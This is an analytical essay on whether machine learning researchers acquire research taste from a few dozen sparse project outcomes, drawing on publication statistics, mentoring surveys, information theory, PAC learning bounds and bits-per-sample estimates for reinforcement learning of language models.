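# What human researchers' sparse feedback shows about learning research skill

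## The argument from human researchers, and four ways to read it

Research taste is a researcher's judgement in choosing problems, experiments and interpretations before anyone can check which choice is right. Machine learning researchers use the term for much of what separates an experienced colleague from a capable beginner. They develop this judgement over several years, while finishing perhaps a few dozen projects each.

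People now cite that small number as evidence in a debate about artificial intelligence. Developers train AI systems on huge amounts of text and very many graded attempts at tasks, and some want systems that can do research. If people learn research judgement from a few dozen results, machines might be able to as well. Whether this follows depends on what people were learning from during those years and whether AI training supplies anything similar.

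### What counts as research taste

In *My research process*, Neel Nanda uses the term for every open-ended decision in a project, though many people use it only for picking a good problem. Nanda works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. These decisions include which problem to take up, which odd result to chase, which experiment would separate two explanations, and which claim in a messy set of findings deserves a reader's attention. No procedure gives the answer to any of them, and feedback comes within hours for some but takes months or years for others.

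Suppose a researcher is testing a new way to train a language model on arithmetic. Four of her five training runs go as she hoped, but in the fifth, the model gets much worse at subtraction while everything else improves. She can put this down to chance and write up the average, repeat the run, or drop her plan and spend two weeks finding out what happened to subtraction. The odd result may come from a bug, or it may be the most interesting thing in the project. She can't tell which from the results she has, and she won't know whether the investigation was worth two weeks until she has done it.

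Nanda thinks decisions like hers draw on explicit knowledge of the field, a sense of which questions matter, enough conviction to keep going through setbacks, and a gut feeling that grows slowly with exposure. He warns that people generally gain conviction long before their intuitions are correct. *You can't skip exploration*, an essay on experimentation by people and AI, describes taste more narrowly, as a learned feel for how much information an experiment will yield. It also separates the ability to come up with good proposals from the ability to recognise them.

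The idea is older than machine learning. The Marginalian (2012) reproduces a passage in which the pathologist W. I. B. Beveridge says taste helps scientists choose fruitful subjects, notice promising clues and decide what to do when they have few facts. He compared it to a writer's feel for a sentence, which only occasionally needs a grammatical check. According to The Marginalian, Beveridge thought taste was partly innate and partly developed through practice. Nanda puts more weight on practice. He thinks talent matters, but that researchers largely learn their taste.

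### The vocabulary of feedback

A project-level outcome is how a whole project turned out, such as whether it worked, whether a conference accepted the paper, or whether anyone used or cited the result. Such feedback is sparse, meaning it arrives rarely compared with the number of decisions it reflects. Dense feedback comes on individual decisions, soon after the researcher makes them. For example, a supervisor who glances at the subtraction run and recognises a common bug gives dense feedback.

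When feedback is sparse, the learner has to work out which of many earlier decisions caused a later outcome, a problem called credit assignment. If a conference rejects the arithmetic paper a year later, the cause could be the topic, the two weeks spent on subtraction, a weak comparison in the main experiment, or an unsympathetic reviewer.

Developers of AI systems face the same problem, and its severity depends on the kind of training. In supervised learning, the system trains on examples that come with the right answer. In reinforcement learning, it tries actions, and the training procedure adjusts it according to a reward. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who later founded Safe Superintelligence, described the simplest form of reinforcement learning in Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*. The model takes thousands of steps, sometimes hundreds of thousands, to produce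 a solution, and it learns nothing until the solution is complete. A grader then scores the solution, and the training procedure applies that one score to every step.

A value function can shorten the wait for feedback, because it is learned to estimate, partway through a task, how well the task will end. In Sutskever's example, a chess player who loses a piece doesn't need to finish the game to know that the last move was bad.

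The difficulty extends to fields where a computer can check the finished work. *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* reproduces a comment by Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI forecast *AI 2027*, about programming tasks that would take a person months. Someone can test the final program, but the work in between may offer no better training signal than a task in a much vaguer field.

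How much a learner gains from a given amount of feedback also depends on its prior, meaning what it already knows or favours before the feedback arrives. A language model gets most of its prior from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning relies heavily on this prior. As Patel explains in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, reinforcement learning has nothing to reward unless the model already has some chance of producing a correct solution.

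Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves for each example or outcome it sees. A footnote in *You can't skip exploration* points out that people use the phrase for two different abilities. One is drawing more general lessons from the same observation, and the other is choosing more informative observations. Research taste is the second kind of ability. A researcher with a little taste picks better experiments, which give her better evidence for developing more of it.

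### The step from people to machines

In these terms the argument is short:

1. People acquire research taste.
2. While they acquire it, they see only a few dozen project-level outcomes.
3. Therefore a learner can acquire research taste from a few dozen project-level outcomes.
4. Therefore a machine could acquire research taste from a few dozen project-level outcomes.

Line 3 could be false even if lines 1 and 2 are true. Line 3 says the learning came from the outcomes, but the first two lines show only that the learning and the outcomes happened over the same years. A medical student may sit a few dozen examinations during her training, but it doesn't follow that the marks taught her medicine.

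Line 4 is also ambiguous. "A machine could" may mean that some possible machine, with some learning process, could do what a human brain does, or that the training methods developers use now could do it. If line 3 holds, human researchers are good evidence for the first claim, since they are physical systems that do it. They are very weak evidence for the second, because a person's success doesn't show that current reinforcement learning works in a similar way.

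Sutskever comes close to making the argument, but only in its modest form. He and Patel were discussing learning in general, using the example of a teenager who can drive after about ten hours of practice without anyone scoring each manoeuvre. Sutskever called the human case "a proof that it can be done". In the same conversation he said that current models generalise dramatically worse than people, and that the human case points to some machine learning principle, which he declined to describe. He also allowed that human neurons may do more computing than researchers assume, which could be an obstacle. His remarks are a reason to look for a better training method, but not to expect that today's methods, applied to thirty finished projects, would produce a researcher with taste.

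Even the modest claim applies only up to human performance. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, writing while *You can't skip exploration* was still an unpublished draft, thinks AI systems would need at least one of three things to choose better experiments: far more experimental observations, superhuman sample efficiency in acquiring taste, or extreme deliberation on top of weak taste. The commenter expects the returns to deliberation to diminish quickly. Human careers are evidence mainly about sample efficiency, and they can't show that superhuman sample efficiency is possible.

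A developer might not need it, though. The essay notes that AI systems could share observations directly between copies, and their combined experience could far exceed any single person's. A system that learned little from each project might then compensate by doing many more projects. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting under *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, expects that AI researchers better than any human would probably have to match people at "reasonably sample efficient learning". But he adds that it might be enough for their learning to be competitive once the AI's structural advantages are counted, which concedes much of the point about volume.

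### Four explanations of the human record

Four explanations could account for taste after so few finished projects, and a developer would act differently on each.

Researchers may learn a great deal from the outcomes themselves. After finishing a project, a researcher knows not only whether it succeeded but also what she expected and where the plan broke. Nanda advises researchers to write down predictions and go back over what went wrong. *Reinforcement learning, agency and taste*, an essay that a fellow at the AI company Anthropic wrote with the company's model Claude Opus 4.7, suggests that people develop an internal evaluator of their own attempts. The external reward only has to anchor that evaluator, so it can be noisy and incomplete. Sutskever's doubts about inherited knowledge also favour this explanation. He argued to Patel that people learn mathematics and programming well even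 though both are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, so people may simply have better learning machinery. On this account, AI lacks a good learning method. With one, a model should improve noticeably after a few dozen outcomes, without extra labels from experts, and should carry the improvement over to new kinds of projects.

The next explanation is a rich prior that a person builds up through twenty years of school, reading and practical experience. Sutskever's argument counts against an inherited prior for programming, but not against this learned one. *You can't skip exploration* makes a similar distinction. It credits evolution with play and curiosity, but says that an untrained person has no instinct for which experiment will be informative about a new material. A doctoral student has had plenty of training before her first project ends, so the few dozen outcomes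 she sees may only adjust judgement that her education had mostly formed. Patel is closer to Sutskever than to this view, because he stresses that people learn from far less data than models do and rejects the reply that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining.

If human researchers can learn from sparse feedback mainly because of what they already know, the result of AI training should depend on what the model knew before its first reward. A few outcomes would do almost nothing for a model unless pretraining had taught it how research tends to go. Pretraining on published papers might not be enough, because papers are a biased sample of research. Nanda warns human readers about the same publication bias.

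It is also possible that the feedback was never sparse, and that line 2 counts the wrong thing. Nanda says that researchers get little data on whether their ideas were good, but that they can find more elsewhere. He compares a mentor's verdict to a label in supervised learning, and doing research alone to slow reinforcement learning. Papers show what worked for other people, and a small experiment can return a result the same day. Patel similarly told Sutskever that junior researchers pick up a way of thinking from a senior one who talks to them and shows them code, without anyone setting a verifiable reward for each step. If this explanation is right, a model trained only on a few dozen final outcomes would remain a beginner. Developers would do better to collect experts' judgements of individual decisions, along with laboratory notes and records of failed experiments.

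It is uncertain how much a learner gains from other people's decisions. *You can't skip exploration* holds that people usually learn more by trying research than by reading or talking about it. *Reinforcement learning, agency and taste* makes the stronger claim that training shapes only what the learner was responsible for. In its example, a child who is given a science project to carry out learns only to carry projects out, unlike a child who runs one from the question to the result. Studies of animals and students support the claim, but it is a conjecture when applied to AI training. If it is right, a model would learn much less from a transcript of an expert's reasoning than from the same expert's comments on the model's own choices.

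The last explanation is that there may be less learned skill than researchers suppose, which would contradict part of line 1. Successful scientists are the survivors of a long selection, and some had early luck or have more computers and better students than their rivals. Their confidence is weak evidence of skill, given Nanda's remark about conviction and correctness. If outcomes depend mostly on things nobody could have judged beforehand, a model trained on those outcomes should soon stop improving, at a low level of skill, whatever the method or number of examples. AI systems would then gain more from running many experiments than from choosing them well. If the skill is real but inborn, a machine could still have something to learn, but successful researchers would no longer be evidence that people acquire the skill from their results. None of these writers holds that taste is mostly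 luck or mostly inborn, though Beveridge describes a partly hard-wired faculty, which leaves some room for talent.

The explanations can each be partly true. A student's schooling may allow her to follow a mentor's objection, and she may learn from a rejected paper which of the mentor's objections to take seriously next time. The importance of each explanation probably also varies with the decision. Quick experiments could give her dense feedback on experimental design, but she would still wait years to see how her choice of problem turned out, and the result would depend partly on luck. Telling the explanations apart requires cases where one source of learning is missing or scarce, such as a researcher who had no mentor, or a model with a lot of pretraining and very few rewards.

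## How much feedback a machine learning researcher receives

The argument from human researchers assumes that people see only a few dozen project-level outcomes while they acquire research taste. Those who make the argument usually base that number on experience. There seems to be no public dataset of projects per researcher in machine learning, but publication records and surveys allow a rough check of the number.

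### Projects and papers

The closest sample is a small one, the 25 researchers whom Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) recruited for a forecasting test in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. Most worked on natural language processing, the part of machine learning that deals with text. They had published an average of 18.6 papers each, with a range from 2 to 90. Without the most prolific researcher, the average is 15.6. Wen and colleagues picked these people for their knowledge of particular topics, so the sample can't show what is typical of the field.

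A doctoral student finishes far fewer. Waschke and Gao, in *The Magical Number 3*, write that most PhD students aim for three first-author papers, and that the number is larger in machine learning. This is their impression, but counts from other fields are similar. According to *How Much Are PhD Students Publishing Before Graduation?* (2016), 500 social scientists who had found posts at American research institutions averaged 4.3 publications before they graduated. Students who didn't find such posts probably had fewer. *On the shoulders of students?* (2011) cites a 1996 survey of more than 9,000 American doctoral students. Only 66% of the engineering students had any research output, though they were still studying and some would have published later.

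Professors, however, publish many more than a few dozen papers on average. Way, Morgan and colleagues (2016), in *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory*, matched 200,476 publications to 2,453 computer science professors in the United States and Canada, or about 82 each. The true figure is higher, because their database covered only about 55% of publications in the 1980s and a little over 85% by 2011. Output also varied a lot, with a fifth of the professors writing about half of the papers.

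These professors had all stayed in academia until at least 2011, because Way and colleagues had no data on anyone who retired or left before then. Many people stop after publishing very little. According to *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026), a large open catalogue lists 5.3 million people who wrote English-language computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. Only 3.7 million of them have at least two papers, so 30% have just one.

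Project length gives another check on the estimate of "a few dozen" outcomes. In *A survey study of success factors in data science projects* (2022), nearly 40% of the professionals who responded said that a project usually takes more than six months, and another 40% said three to six months. Someone who works on one three-to-six-month project at a time would finish two to four a year. At three a year, she would need eight years to reach two dozen outcomes and twelve to reach three dozen. The respondents mostly worked in business, so this is only a loose guide to research. "A few dozen" looks reasonable for roughly the first decade of a research career, but too high for a new doctoral graduate and too low for a senior professor.

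Paper counts are an imperfect measure of project counts, with errors in both directions. They miss the projects that researchers abandon. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, explain that a researcher whose new method fails to beat the best existing one may quickly drop it, because a conference is unlikely to publish it. Nobody keeps a public list of dropped projects, so any estimate of their share is a guess. If researchers abandon a third of their projects, 18.6 papers correspond to about 28 projects. The number rises to 37 if they abandon half and 56 if they abandon two thirds.

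Paper counts overstate the number of projects per researcher because several people list the same paper. *More Papers, Not More Output* (Leibel, 2026) compared the first ten years of publishing for researchers who started in the late 1990s and those who started in the early 2010s. The later group had 22% to 46% more papers, depending on the field, but the number of authors per paper had grown by 39% to 62%. When credit was divided among coauthors, output per person was stable or falling. Computer science was not among the five fields studied, but the same thing can happen wherever teams write papers together.

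Leibel's way of dividing credit starts from a formula in which the author in position *i* on a paper with *n* authors receives a share of

(1/*n*) × (1/*i* + 1/(*i*+1) + … + 1/*n*).

He then moves the second-largest share to the last author, because last authors usually contribute more than those in the middle. On a paper with five authors, the first gets 46%, the last gets 26%, and the three in between get 16%, 9% and 4%. By this measure, a researcher with eighteen such papers, who was first author on six and held each middle position on four, has contributed about four papers' worth of work. The method only makes sense where author order reflects contribution, as it seems to in machine learning. Way and colleagues looked for publications that list authors alphabetically, and none of the top machine learning conferences was among them.

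A researcher can get credit for a paper without getting much feedback from it. A fourth author who ran one evaluation can learn little about her own judgement from the paper's rejection, because other people chose the problem and the method. Professors often choose the problem and leave the experiments to others. Way and colleagues found that 70% of professors were first author on a smaller share of their papers in their second three years on the job than in their first three. As professors train students, they move towards the last position, which usually goes to the supervisor. The outcomes of these later papers may teach them a good deal about which problems to give a student, but much less about how to design an experiment.

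### How long each kind of feedback takes

Nanda sorts research decisions by how long it takes to find out whether they were right. Tactical decisions, such as how to debug code, design a particular experiment or interpret a single plot, can usually be judged within minutes or days. Strategic decisions, such as which problem to choose or whether to make a major change of direction, take months or years to judge, and he expects people to improve at them more slowly. He puts setting priorities and knowing when to give up in between, at a few weeks.

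| Delay | Signal | Decisions it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to days | An error message, a plot, a finished training run | Fixing code, setting up the next experiment, checking whether an effect is real |
| Weeks | A mentor's verdict, or a series of experiments that leads nowhere | Which experiments to run first, what a set of results means, whether to continue |
| Months | Reviews, and acceptance or rejection | Which comparisons to include, how strong a claim the evidence supports, how to present it |
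| Years | Citations, and use by other people | Choice of problem and research direction |

The researcher whose model got worse at subtraction would receive all four kinds of feedback. If she repeats the run overnight, she knows by morning whether the effect is stable. At their next meeting, her mentor can say whether it deserves two weeks of her time. Some months later, reviewers say whether her explanation convinced them. She may not find out for years whether anyone else needed the finding.

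By then the result also depends on many things she didn't decide. Another group may have published a similar finding first, or the field may have moved to a different kind of model. Reviews come sooner but are somewhat unreliable. The feedback most relevant to her choice of problem is therefore late and noisy as well as rare.

A mentor could respond on the same day, but the actual delay depends on how often the mentor and the researcher talk. Nature (2025) surveyed more than 3,700 doctoral students in all fields, and about half said that their supervisors spent less than an hour a week with them. In the American part of the survey, 273 of 568 students said so (Nature Portfolio, 2025). The Belgian research funder F.R.S.-FNRS asked 836 people with doctorates how often they had met their supervisors to discuss their research. In its report, *Supervision during PhD*, 21% reported several meetings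 a week and 39% reported one a month or fewer. Advice therefore ranges from dense feedback to feedback almost as sparse as reviews, depending on the student.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher works 48 weeks a year for six years, or 288 weeks in total. She finishes 3 projects a year. Each week she runs 5 experiments, discusses 5 decisions with a mentor and reads 4 papers. These rates are assumed, not measured. The middle column of the table shows the totals for this case, with slower and faster rates on either side.

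| Signal over six years | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project outcomes | 6 (1 a year) | 18 (3 a year) | 30 (5 a year) |
| Experiments | 576 (2 a week) | 1,440 (5 a week) | 5,760 (20 a week) |
| Decisions discussed with a mentor | 288 (1 a week) | 1,440 (5 a week) | 2,880 (10 a week) |
| Papers read | 288 (1 a week) | 1,152 (4 a week) | 2,880 (10 a week) |

In the middle case, the researcher sees 18 outcomes and 4,032 other signals, or 224 other signals per outcome. This ratio changes a lot with the assumptions, but outcomes remain a small minority. Even if she finishes projects at the fast rate and does everything else at the slow rate, she gets 38 other signals per outcome.

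The mentoring figure is probably the most generous. Five decisions in a one-hour meeting leave twelve minutes for each, and many students don't get the full hour. A student who sees her supervisor once a month and settles three questions each time would collect 216 judgements in six years instead of 1,440. She might make up the difference by asking a postdoctoral researcher at the next desk, but the surveys of supervisors wouldn't record that feedback.

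The number of experiments is also hard to check. Published papers are a poor guide, since a table with ten results may come from ten training runs or from three hundred. *How Developers Iterate on Machine Learning Workflows* (2018) used 105 applied papers to study how developers revise their systems, and it warns that such papers focus on results and the model and give less detail about data preparation.

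The amount of feedback also depends on what counts as a project. Nanda advises newcomers to start with projects of one to five days, then work in sprints of one or two weeks, switching to something else after each sprint unless the work is going very well. A researcher who worked in two-week sprints for six years would complete 144 of them. Each would give her some evidence on whether the idea was a good choice, well before any reviewer saw it. This is a real objection to the claim that researchers get feedback on problem choice only a few dozen times. But in two weeks she can usually find out only whether an idea is workable, and she learns little about whether the answer would matter to anyone.

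### Why the larger counts do not settle the matter

The table suggests that research feedback is dense, at least for tactical decisions, so there may well be no puzzle about how researchers learn to make them. A person who has watched over a thousand experiments succeed or fail has had plenty of practice at designing them.

A researcher gets less feedback on her choice of problem than on her experiments. In the middle case, each project contains 80 experiments, all based on the same choice of problem. She may learn from them that one optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a network during training) is more stable than another, or that her test set was too small. But if the project was a bad idea from the start, all 80 results reflect that mistake.

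Statisticians have a standard correction for observations that come in groups like this. If there are *n* observations in groups of *m*, they are worth about as much as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Here ρ measures how similar the observations within a group are, from 0 if they are no more alike than observations from different groups to 1 if they all repeat each other. With 1,440 experiments in groups of 80, a ρ of 0 leaves all 1,440. A ρ of 0.1 already reduces them to 162, and a ρ of 1 leaves 18, which is just the number of projects. Nobody has measured ρ for research decisions. It is presumably low for a question like how to set a learning rate and close to 1 for a question like whether the problem was worth a year.

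A mentor can help with the decisions that experiments don't settle. She can say in a minute that a problem is dull, or that three groups have already failed at it. However, 1,440 verdicts from one mentor share the same blind spots, and a student may learn to predict her mentor without learning to predict how research turns out. If the mentor learned to recognize good problems from her own projects and those of her earlier students, she is passing on lessons from many more outcomes than her current student has seen, even though each person received sparse feedback.

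Researchers can supplement the few outcomes they see in their own work by reading papers, which report outcomes from thousands of other people's projects but omit most of the failures. Suppose 40 groups try the same idea, it works for four of them, and only those four publish. A student who reads every paper on the subject will see four successes in four attempts and overrate the idea. Reading more carefully won't correct the error, because the other 36 attempts were never published.

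Karl and colleagues think this publication bias is particularly severe in machine learning, because reviewers treat better performance on a benchmark (a standard test) as a stand-in for a paper's worth. They compare the research community to "a reinforcement learning algorithm without negative feedback". They say a paper showing that an established method does worse than expected has a fair chance of publication, and one of their examples is the well-known 1994 work on why recurrent networks were hard to train. A paper about a new method that fails to improve on the old ones has much less chance. Beginners experience this second kind of failure more often, and it is the kind they most need to see in other people's work.

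Some of the reported successes are doubtful too. In some machine learning competitions, according to an analysis cited by Karl and colleagues, the winner's advantage was smaller than the noise in the evaluation. A reader who trusts such a win is learning from incorrect feedback.

Papers do contain some failures. Researchers usually test a new method against older ones and report all the scores, including those of the methods that did worse. Wen and colleagues extracted 7,585 comparisons between pairs of ideas from such results in conference papers. However, the older method in a comparison had often worked well enough to be published in its own time. The results can help a reader choose between two credible methods, but they don't show how often ideas of that kind never reach a published comparison.

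Finishing more projects may not improve judgement much either. *Impact and Productivity of PhD Graduates of Computer Science/Engineering Departments* (2017) examined 15 Greek university departments and found no evident correlation between how many papers people wrote and the impact of their work, for graduates or their supervisors. If each outcome taught researchers a lot about choosing problems, we might expect those who wrote more papers to do work with more impact. This is weak evidence, though, since people may write many papers because they choose quick, unambitious problems.

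### What nobody records

The two largest gaps in all these counts are failed projects and informal advice. A researcher who drops an idea after three months may mention it to a few colleagues and then forget the details. If someone talks her out of a bad experiment over lunch, nobody records the advice, and both of them may have forgotten the conversation a year later. Nobody knows whether these omissions outweigh the overcounting from shared authorship.

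The gaps matter even more for comparisons between people. Suppose two researchers each have ten papers, and one of them has much better taste. She may have learned more from the same ten outcomes, abandoned thirty other projects, or shared an office with someone who talked her out of starting them. Her list of publications would look the same in all three cases, so it can't measure her sample efficiency. To measure it, a laboratory would have to log its experiments, abandoned ideas and conversations as they happened, starting before anyone knew which projects would succeed.

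## What a few dozen outcomes can teach in theory

Mathematics can partly answer how much a researcher could have learned from her projects' outcomes, without any data on researchers. Even a complete log of her projects wouldn't show this. Information theory limits how much 30 outcomes can teach, and learning theory gives conditions under which 30 will very probably be enough.

### Counting the bits

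Suppose a researcher has a list of strategies for choosing projects that seem equally likely to be the best. Each project either succeeds or fails, so its outcome carries at most one bit of information and at best rules out half the list. Thirty projects can produce 2³⁰ different sequences of successes and failures, and she can tell two strategies apart only if they lead her to expect different sequences. Thirty outcomes can therefore separate at most 2³⁰ strategies, or about a billion.

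That figure assumes that good choices always succeed and bad ones always fail. Suppose instead that the outcome matches the true merit of the choice only 70% of the time, which is an error rate *e* of 0.3. Each outcome then carries at most

1 − H(*e*) bits, where H(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*).

H(*e*), the binary entropy of the error rate, measures how uncertain she is about whether a given outcome misled her. For an error rate of 0.3 it is about 0.88, which leaves 0.12 bits per outcome. Thirty outcomes carry about 3.6 bits, enough to separate about 12 strategies.

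| Outcome matches merit | Bits per outcome | Bits from 30 outcomes | Strategies they can separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 30 | About 1.07 billion |
| 90% | 0.53 | 15.9 | About 62,000 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 8.3 | About 325 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 3.6 | About 12 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 0.9 | Fewer than 2 |

Nobody has measured how often outcomes match merit in machine learning research, so 70% is only an illustration. At that rate she would need about 253 outcomes to tell a billion strategies apart, which is 84 years of work at three projects a year. Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes she always picks the most informative project possible.

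A few bits can still make a big difference. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a paper on training language models with random rewards, proves that picking one of eight training runs conveys at most three bits, but adds that a single bit can determine whether the chosen candidate is perfect or poor. If one of the researcher's 12 strategies is far better than the others, 3.6 bits might greatly improve her work, though they aren't enough to identify that strategy among a million.

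### Choosing from a finite list

Learning theorists ask how many examples a learner needs before she can trust a rule that fits all of them. Here a rule is anything that predicts, from a description of a project, whether the project will succeed. The standard answer appears in lecture slides by Ngo, *Computational Learning Theory*. If the learner has a finite list H of rules and finds one that agrees with *m* examples, where

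*m* ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

then with probability at least 1 − δ, that rule is wrong on no more than a fraction ε of future cases.

The proof starts with a bad rule, meaning one that is wrong more than 20% of the time. Such a rule has less than a 0.8 chance of fitting any one example, so the chance that it fits all 30 is below 0.8³⁰, or about 1 in 800. The more bad rules there are on the list, the more likely it is that at least one fits by luck, and 95% confidence requires keeping that chance below 5%. This calculation allows a list of about 40 rules. With ε = 0.2, δ = 0.05 and 30 examples, the formula allows only about 20, because it rounds in the cautious direction.

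This guarantee covers the worst case, in which every wrong rule is only slightly too inaccurate and so is hard to catch. A lucky or well-placed learner can do better. If every wrong rule were no better than a coin toss, each would have a one-in-a-billion chance of fitting 30 examples, and the researcher could safely choose from a list of about 54 million. The bit count, however, is a limit that no learning method can beat using the outcomes alone.

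The guarantee also depends on conditions that research rarely meets. One is that the list contains a perfect rule, which *Occam's Razor and PAC Learning* (2014) calls a strong assumption. If outcomes match merit 70% of the time, about nine of the 30 projects would contradict even a perfect judge of merit, so the researcher couldn't discard a rule after one miss. The examples should also be a random sample of the cases she will later judge, but she only finds out what happened to the projects she chose, so she may never learn that she turned down a good idea.

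Longer lists need few extra examples, because the formula uses the logarithm of the list's length. For a billion rules, 119 noiseless examples are enough. But a learner who rules out nothing in advance needs far more. Suppose she describes each project by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone has tried the idea before and whether a small test is possible. There are about a million combinations of features, and a rule can assign success or failure to each one separately. The number of possible rules is then 2 raised to the power of about a million, and by the formula she needs 3.6 million projects. If she assumes instead that success depends on just one of the 20 features, and that either a yes or a no could predict it, she has 40 possible rules and needs 34 projects.

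A prior can have the same effect as shortening the list, without removing any rules. The learner spreads a total weight of 1 over the rules according to how plausible she finds them, and picks the rule with the most weight among those that fit her examples. In the formula, 1 divided by the weight of the correct rule replaces the length of the list. If her education led her to give that rule a weight of 1 in 20, 30 noiseless projects are enough, even if millions of other rules share the rest of the weight. Lecture notes from the University of Washington point out that counting the rules is useless when there are infinitely many, but the weighted version can handle an infinite list too.

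The essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* applies the same reasoning to comparisons between people and AI systems. It argues that a learner with strong priors can reach good conclusions from a handful of observations, while one with a flat prior over a vast set of hypotheses needs enormous amounts of data even for simple tasks. One commenter objected that an ideal learner needs that much data only if what it is learning is enormously complex. Another replied that this ideal learner's prior is far from flat, since it favours simple hypotheses.

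A prior can also be wrong. If success depends on a combination of two features, the correct rule isn't on the list of 40 one-feature rules, and observing more projects won't add it. But a learner with only 30 noisy outcomes needs a strong prior. Those outcomes can help her choose from a short list, but the list itself must come from another source.

### One decision among a hundred

Both calculations treat a project as a single choice, but a project contains many. Suppose the researcher makes 100 independent decisions in each project. Each decision raises or lowers the project's final value by one unit, and she sees only the total. She wants to know whether one habit, such as running a small pilot first, raises or lowers that total.

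The other 99 decisions are noise as far as this question is concerned. Each has a variance of 1, so their sum has a variance of 99 and typically moves the total by about 10 units, ten times the effect she is looking for. If she keeps the habit and averages the totals over *n* projects, the other decisions tend to cancel out, and her estimate has a standard error of

√(99/*n*).

After 30 projects, the standard error of the researcher's estimate is 1.8, and she would be right about whether the habit helps only about 71% of the time. After 99 projects, the standard error falls to 1, the size of the effect itself, and her estimate would still have the wrong sign about one time in six. If she sees only whether each project's total was above or below zero, which is closer to acceptance or rejection, she needs more than 150 projects to match the precision of 99 totals.

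The same projects can also teach her about other habits, provided she remembers what she did and the decisions vary independently. In practice, decisions often vary together. Someone who always runs pilots may also always pick cautious topics, and if the two habits never occur apart, no number of projects will separate their effects.

She needs far fewer projects if she can explain part of the total. If she works out what 90 of the other decisions contributed and subtracts it, the remaining variance is 9, and nine projects give her the precision that previously took 99. Reinforcement learning uses a similar method. *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (2026) explains that subtracting a suitable baseline from the reward reduces noise in the training signal without biasing it, and that averaging over what happens after a decision also removes noise. A value function can estimate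 both the baseline and the average, and people may do something similar when they judge a project by its intermediate results.

### Learning why a project failed

The main reply to these calculations is that a researcher gets far more than one bit from a project, because the researcher sees why it failed. Patel makes this point at the end of *Bits per sample*, his 2025 essay on how little information reinforcement learning gets from each attempt. His example is an entrepreneur who has already run one company. She learned a great deal by observing and reflecting as she ran it, but very little from the one bit that records whether it succeeded.

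The reply changes only the number of bits per project in the calculation. Suppose a failed project could have any of 16 equally likely causes, such as a bug, a test set that was too small, or a false assumption about the data. If the researcher identifies the cause with certainty, she gains four bits. If she is right only 70% of the time, and her mistakes are spread evenly over the other causes, she still gains about 1.9 bits, about 16 times as much as she would from an outcome that is 70% reliable. Thirty diagnoses with 70% accuracy carry about 58 bits. They also help with credit assignment, because each one points to a particular decision.

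Experiments on AI systems give some support to the idea. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), a system that learned to write prompts for a language model converged in fewer than half the usual number of training steps when it could read critiques of its earlier failures. The paper attributes the speedup to the extra information in the critiques, but it doesn't measure whether that is the cause.

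The extra bits are useful only if the learner can interpret them. A beginner who has never heard of a certain kind of bug can't diagnose it, however clearly it shows in her plots. *Verification with Transfer* (2026), a theoretical paper on checking AI answers, takes from earlier work the principle that a learner may not be able to use the information it receives. A researcher's diagnoses therefore depend on her prior beliefs, and she may also prefer explanations that let her keep her favourite idea.

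Repetition also reduces the amount of usable information. *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines a training method in which a stronger model comments on every token (a word or piece of a word) that a weaker model writes. Different tokens can push the weaker model in nearly the same direction, and some of the remaining signal applies only to one attempt, so counting tokens can greatly overstate what the model can reuse. Similarly, a researcher who diagnoses the same careless mistake in five projects learns much less than five times as much as from diagnosing it once.

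The reply also undercuts the argument from human researchers, which depends on people learning taste from a few dozen outcomes. If most of the learning comes from seeing why projects fail, then a few dozen projects can teach taste, but a few dozen outcomes can't. The original calculation still applies to any judgement that a researcher can't improve by diagnosing failures. She can usually find out why her code failed, but it is much harder to find out why nobody took up a correct and clearly written result. When she is learning to choose problems, she may therefore have little more than the outcome to learn from.

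### The same count for language models

Much of this debate comes from work on reinforcement learning for language models, where the bit count is easier to make precise. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman and Thinking Machines, 2025) gives the most careful version, for policy gradient methods. These methods make the steps of a well-scored attempt more likely and those of a badly scored attempt less likely. The attempt, which exists before anyone grades it, determines the direction of each change to the model. The reward only scales that change, through a single number for how far the score was above or below average. Everything the model learns about what the grader wants must come through that number. If the number can take *B* values, it carries at most log₂ *B* bits, regardless of the size of the model or the length of the attempt.

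In one experiment by Schulman and Thinking Machines, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At one bit per attempt, it could learn at most about 320,000 bits from the rewards. They predicted that a small add-on to the network could hold everything the model learned, and an add-on with 3 million adjustable numbers did as well as retraining the whole model. This result fits their argument but is a weak test of it, because the add-on had room for nearly 19 bits per attempt by the estimate they cite of two bits per adjustable number. They caution that the one-bit limit may apply only to policy gradients, since a system that learned to predict its environment could learn more from each attempt.

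Toby Ord compares this with pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). He estimates that a model can gain about three bits per token for most of pretraining, but less than one bit per 10,000 tokens in reinforcement learning on long reasoning problems, and perhaps less than one per million on tasks that take a person hours. He quotes Steve Newman, who asked how developers would train models to run month-long projects and called a single bit per month "a slow way to make progress". An AI system that learned research only from whether its projects succeeded would have the same problem.

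Patel adds that an attempt usually carries less than one bit, because the learner often knows roughly what will happen. If the attempt succeeds with probability *p*, its outcome carries the binary entropy of *p*, which is one bit when *p* is 50% but only 0.08 bits when *p* is 1%. Being shown a correct answer that one gave a 1% chance carries 6.6 bits. His point holds for low pass rates, but his formulas also make reinforcement learning look more informative than supervised learning above a 50% pass rate. That can't be right on average, since anyone who is shown the correct answer also knows whether her own answer was correct. The point about low pass rates has a counterpart in research careers, where someone who chooses projects that are 95% certain to succeed gets at most 0.29 bits from each outcome.

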